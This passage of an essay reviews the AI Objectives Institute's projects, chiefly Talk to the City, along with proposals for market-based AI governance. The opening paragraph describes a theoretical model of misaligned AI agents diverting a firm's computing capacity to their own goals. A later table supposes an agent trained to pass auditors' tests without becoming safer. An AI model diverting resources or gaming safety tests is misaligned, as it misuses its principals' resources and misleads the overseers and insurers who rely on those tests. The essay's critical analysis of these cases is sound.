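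Prices might restrain misaligned AI agents without a regulator. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which agents divert some of a firm's computing capacity to a task of their own. The more they divert, the more valuable the remaining useful capacity becomes, so they have a reason to return to work. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits everyone, and this risk reduces the return to honest work more than it reduces the reward from diversion. Pinter's central estimates imply little diversion for now, but they deserve little weight because they come from asking AI models for plausible numbers.

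### Using alignment methods on institutions

LaCroix and Bengio make the most direct argument for the second claim. A firm that maximizes profit within the law will often end up at the edge of what is legal, so a small error in the law can cause real harm. More precise rules may not help, because moral behaviour is too complicated to write down. They compare this with the history of AI, in which programs built from explicit rules did badly at tasks such as translation that neural networks later did well. Restating a neural network as a list of rules could require exponentially more rules as the number of layers grows. They infer that governments should rely less on detailed rules and more on general principles, which people apply using judgement. Civil servants might have more discretion, and companies might have to serve the common good, with auditors assessing how well they did.

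The inference is weaker than the comparison. A pollution tax is an explicit rule, but it doesn't push firms to the edge of what is allowed, because it changes what is profitable instead of setting a limit. Firms can still hide pollution from the tax collector, but an official with discretion would have the same trouble finding it. Neural networks learn from enormous numbers of examples, while an official sees relatively few cases and may never learn which decisions were mistakes. LaCroix and Bengio concede that clear rules make decisions more consistent and less open to corruption. They point to Canada's principle-based accounting standards as an alternative to American rules, but give no evidence that Canadian companies behave better.

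Other work in this direction is also at the proposal stage. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests AI intermediaries that would pay suppliers according to how much their customers benefit. A search of research preprints found no controlled test of an alignment method on a real firm, market or public agency. The search could have missed one, especially since economists often publish elsewhere, but there is clearly much less evidence for this half of the premise.

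Experiments on AI agents might eventually fill some of the gap by providing easily repeated trials of ways to organize people. Srinivasan and colleagues could run the same project 30 times with agents that had no memory of earlier attempts, which a company can't do with its staff. But a company that appointed a safety lead because of their results would mostly be adopting an idea that came from human organizations in the first place. It would also have little basis for predicting the benefit, since the harm from working in a team ranged from 1 to 59 points among models from a single developer.

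## What the institute's projects did and found

Most of AOI's projects concern the repair of institutions, the half of Eckersley's premise with less evidence behind it. They usually gave institutions AI tools and seldom applied methods from AI alignment. The best documented is Talk to the City, which uses a language model to summarize what a large group of people say they want. The idea seems to have been Eckersley's own. In a page of notes titled *Talk to the City*, Nishio, a Japanese developer who has worked with the tool, quotes Anders Sandberg as saying that Eckersley thought of it while the two were discussing how AI could elicit preferences from large populations.

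The connection with the premise is fairly direct, since a better account of what people want might give an institution a better target.

### How Talk to the City works

A survey with fixed answers can only measure opinions on questions its author thought to ask. Free-text answers avoid this limit, but someone has to read them all. The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024), a technical description of the tool, puts the usual cost of processing about a hundred paragraph-long answers at under $10.

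Suppose a union asks its members how to improve their working conditions, and one writes, "There are only two of us on nights, and the heating fails every winter." The language model extracts the claims that night shifts need more staff and that the heating needs repair. It sorts all the members' claims into topics and subtopics, and links each claim to the words it came from. A union official can start with "staffing", see how many members raised it, and then read this member's sentence. The tool also suggests why groups of members disagree.

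The links to quotations are the main safeguard, because anyone who doubts a claim can check it against what the person wrote. Finding a claim that the model missed, however, still requires reading the original answers. The AI Objectives Institute first considered a riskier design, in which a chatbot would represent each cluster of opinion and users could question a kind of simulated citizens' assembly. An official might then have acted on an answer that no citizen gave.

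AOI intended the tool for leaders who don't want to impose their own framing on a discussion. But whoever commissions a report chooses the question and can edit the model's instructions, including the suggested themes. A union leader who wanted to avoid criticism could suggest themes that leave no obvious place for it.

### The Michigan interviews

In July and August 2023, AOI worked with the non-profit Silent Cry to interview 12 people in Michigan, ten of them former prisoners, about returning to ordinary life. Nishio summarizes the case study in *Using AI to Give People a Voice*. The recordings lasted about eight hours. Common problems included digital literacy, jobs and housing discrimination. In a conversation transcribed by PDIS, a Taiwanese government office for digital innovation, AOI's Brittney Gallagher told of a man whose mother drove him home after his release. They passed a bus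 stop where someone seemed to be talking to himself, presumably into a phone headset.

This project produced the only detailed accuracy figures for the tool. The model extracted 529 claims, slightly more than one per minute of video. Each participant reviewed the report and flagged claims that were wrong, misplaced or inappropriate, and AOI's staff then edited or deleted them. According to the process card, 26 claims (4.91%) had problems, and staff removed 15 (2.84%).

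Those are good results, and the people who gave the interviews were well placed to judge whether a claim matched what they had said. But the figures don't include omissions, which are harder to notice than errors. They also come from a dozen long interviews, so they are a poor guide to how the model handles thousands of short comments in another language. AOI gave a worse figure for its reports in general, saying that up to 10% of the extracted opinions were redundant or filed under the wrong topic. In Michigan the model also used the word "convict", which went against the community's norms.

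In May 2024 AOI was still comparing the tool with older statistical methods of sorting text, so it did not yet know how much the language model added. Gallagher talked about continuing the conversation in Ohio and New York. Neither the process card nor Nishio's summary mentions a policy that changed because of the interviews.

### Taiwan, Japan and Yemen

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs collected opinions about generative AI online in 2023, then held workshops in Taipei and Tainan. The AI Objectives Institute turned the open data into an interactive report in English and Mandarin, which is one of the examples on its archived product page, *Talk to the City*. The ministry's *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* acknowledges that workshop participants were volunteers or invited experts and that designers were heavily over-represented, but it still calls the participants' views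 a sufficient basis for national governance. Talk to the City can't correct for this unrepresentative mix of participants, so a summary that is faithful to every one of them can still mislead the ministry about what people in Taiwan think.

The tool spread furthest in Japan. In May 2024, Nishio's *TTTC* used it to map 5,957 opinions from 2,013 people who had sent comments on AI and copyright to the Agency for Cultural Affairs. That summer Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo on a platform that anyone could contribute to. He lost to the incumbent, Yuriko Koike. According to a speaker in a conversation archived on SayIt, a collection of public transcripts, Koike was impressed enough to bring him in as an adviser. His task was to help the city with "broad listening", the Japanese name for using AI to analyse large numbers of public comments.

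Tokyo then asked the public what the city should be like in the 2050s and received 27,915 opinions. Nishio, in *Shin Tokyo 2050 Broad Listening*, names Talk to the City as one of the methods used to analyse them. According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *ブロードリスニングによって集まった意見について* ("On the opinions gathered through broad listening"), officials reorganized the policy areas in the city's long-term strategy based partly on the analysis. They split "safety and security" into urban resilience, disaster prevention, public safety and medical care, and added an area for young people. They also gave tourism, previously part of "culture and entertainment", its own area.

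This is the clearest case of a decision that changed after a government used the tool. But the change was to a plan's headings, which don't necessarily affect what a city spends. The document places summaries of the opinions beside related strategies, but this doesn't show that the opinions led to the strategies. Some summaries could hardly have guided anyone, such as one reporting that people want a city with little or no crime. Others are more specific. Under tourism, some people complained about crowding and wanted the city to reconsider what foreign visitors pay. The strategies listed beside these opinions include developing tourism further, promoting it at night, and making Tokyo the world's best city for food.

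AOI has kept Talk to the City going as an online service with open-source code, according to the project's code page (AI Objectives Institute, *Talk to the City*). CMI, a Finnish foundation that mediates in conflicts, based a consultation in Yemen on it. Senior members of Yemen's political parties had agreed on a vision of a federal democratic republic by 2040, largely without consulting the young. CMI used a chatbot to ask young party members seven questions over WhatsApp, and they replied with voice messages in Yemeni Arabic. Kufus (2026), in *AI-Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen*, found broad support for the vision but sharp divisions over reconciliation, international involvement, and whether democracy or stability should come first. A mediator could use these findings, but it isn't clear what the mediators did differently as a result. Kufus also advises CMI on digital peacemaking,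 so this isn't an independent evaluation.

A completion rate from Yemen was later repeated as a response rate. CMI (2025) reported that 94.53% was the completion rate for the survey questions. CMI (2026) reported that Adam Schumacher, AOI's programme director for the tool, had cited a 94% response rate as a sign of what trust can achieve. If a thousand people receive an invitation, a hundred start the survey and 94 finish it, the completion rate is 94% but the response rate is no more than 10%. The completion rate is encouraging for a survey about politics in a country at war, because it shows that people who started were willing to go on, but it doesn't show how many were willing to start.

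### Why better information may not change an institution

Talk to the City helps most where an institution wants to serve people but doesn't know how. Tokyo's planners apparently hadn't realized that tourism deserved its own heading, and they had no strong reason to resist once they did. The complaints about crowding are a harder test, because a city that earns money from visitors has a reason to want more of them. Similarly, the factory's owners would learn little new from a report quoting their coughing neighbours, and the filter would still cost them $30,000 a year.

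It may also help indirectly, if other people act on what they read. The neighbours might discover that most of them would pay $30 each for the filter, or voters might punish a council that published their complaints and ignored them. But once a consultation has consequences, people have reasons to manipulate it. Officials can ask a narrower question, and a campaign group can submit the same opinion a thousand times. This is another example of Goodhart's law, with a count of opinions as the measure. The developers of Kouchou AI, a Japanese tool modelled partly on Talk to the City, evidently expected something like this, since Nishio's *public information AI* lists a defence against a "majority attack" as a planned feature.

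### A plan to map incentives

In December 2023, AOI and another non-profit, MetaGov, proposed a project that would use language models to identify the incentives of people and organizations described in large collections of documents. The proposal came from Bruno Marnette of AOI, who also led the work on Talk to the City, and Philipp Zahn of MetaGov.

For the factory, the method would start with documents such as news stories, company accounts and council minutes. A model would list the parties involved and match them to Wikipedia entries where it could, a step that already worked in many cases. It would then work through a long series of questions about each party's motives and group the answers into a fixed list of goals, such as profit, clean air and re-election. On a second reading, it would fill in a table with a row for each party and a column for each goal. Each cell would hold a score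 and the reasons different sources gave for it. Two more tables would record which parties influence one another and how achieving one goal affects the others. The team hoped eventually to estimate what each party would gain from each possible action and use game theory to predict what the parties would do.

This is probably the closest AOI came to writing down the objective that an institution actually pursues. Its weakness is its reliance on documents. The factory's annual report will describe the motives its owners want people to believe in, and their critics may attribute worse ones. The team planned to build separate models from opposing sources and compare them, which would reveal a disagreement but not settle it. It is better to test the table's predictions. If it implies that the owners will vent smoke through a side door, someone can check whether they do.

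One respondent to the team's request for feedback, who wrote instructions for language models professionally, thought the plan was worthwhile but likely to keep a sizeable team busy for quite a while. Each instruction would need its own set of 100 to 10,000 test questions to detect small improvements. The team had estimated that a model could read about 2,000 long articles for around $100, so the expensive part would have been checking the results. The respondent also expected hedge funds to be interested. The team preferred to keep the project non-profit and open-source, but a map of people's incentives is as useful for exploiting those incentives as for improving them.

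Case studies were scheduled for mid-2024, but it isn't clear that the team completed any. AOI also said early on that it was building a prototype of the Open Agency Architecture, a design in which separate human or AI components each handle a limited part of a problem and people oversee the points where the components connect. The prototype would have tested the premise well, because the same design was supposed to work for both institutions and AI systems. It isn't clear whether AOI finished this prototype, two others called Moral Mirror (also reported as Mindful Mirror) and Lucid Lens, or the AI Supply Chain Observatory.

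### Making AI developers pay for risk

In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) returned to Eckersley's idea of adding missing incentives to a market. Tomei and Franklin both listed AOI among their affiliations. The paper describes AI risk as a market failure because firms neither measure AI's private costs properly nor price its externalities. It proposes four remedies. Insurers can charge more for riskier systems, auditors can check what developers claim, large customers can set safety standards for what they buy, and investors can examine the risks before they put money in. All four depend on information, so Tomei and colleagues also want developers to publish standardized disclosures.

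They value an investment in AI with the formula

RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the average return, σ(X) is the standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies, and λ is how strongly the investor dislikes that variation. Suppose that a developer earns $12 million a year from an AI agent, and that each year there is a 10% chance of an incident that does $40 million of harm. If the developer has to pay for the harm, its average return is $8 million and the standard deviation is $12 million. With λ at 0.5, the product is worth only $2 million a year to it.

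Suppose that $2 million of safety testing each year would reduce the chance of an incident to 2%, and that an insurer charges the expected loss plus 25%. The premium is $5 million without testing and $1 million with it. The developer spends $2 million on testing to save $4 million on insurance, and the public is safer.

But the insurer can't observe the chance of an incident. It sees only a proxy, an audit report or a test score. Suppose the developer can spend $0.5 million to train its agent to pass the auditor's tests without making it any safer.

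| Developer's choice | Spending on tests | Premium | Profit | Chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | 0 | 5 | 7 | 10% |
| Real testing | 2 | 1 | 9 | 2% |
| Training to pass the tests | 0.5 | 1 | 10.5 | 10% |

(Money is in millions of dollars a year.)

The third choice is the most profitable and no safer than the first. Firm A did much the same when it hid half of y from the tax collector. Tomei and colleagues' case study contains a milder example. When commercial property insurance became more expensive, some owners installed new roofs, which made their buildings safer. But owners also accepted higher deductibles, agreeing to bear more of any loss themselves. A higher deductible reduces the premium without protecting the building.

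The example also assumes that the developer has to pay for the harm. If the victims are outsiders who can't make it pay, the developer makes the most money by skipping both the testing and the insurance and keeping the whole $12 million. Tomei and colleagues note that E(X) leaves out externalities unless someone includes them, and that uncertainty about liability law makes AI risks harder to insure. They don't claim that markets can protect society on their own. Insurance is better suited to another problem they discuss at length, which is that companies are reluctant to adopt AI when they can't tell what it might cost them. Those companies already bear the loss, so they have a reason to buy insurance.

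An insurer has an advantage over a tax collector because it pays for its own mistakes. If it charges $1 million for a risk that costs $4 million a year on average, it has a strong reason to find out why. With many unrelated clients, it would find out fairly soon. But Tomei and colleagues point out that many AI products rely on the same few underlying models, so one flaw could cause failures across whole industries. An insurer might then see years of low claims and conclude that its tests were working, before all its clients claimed at the same time.
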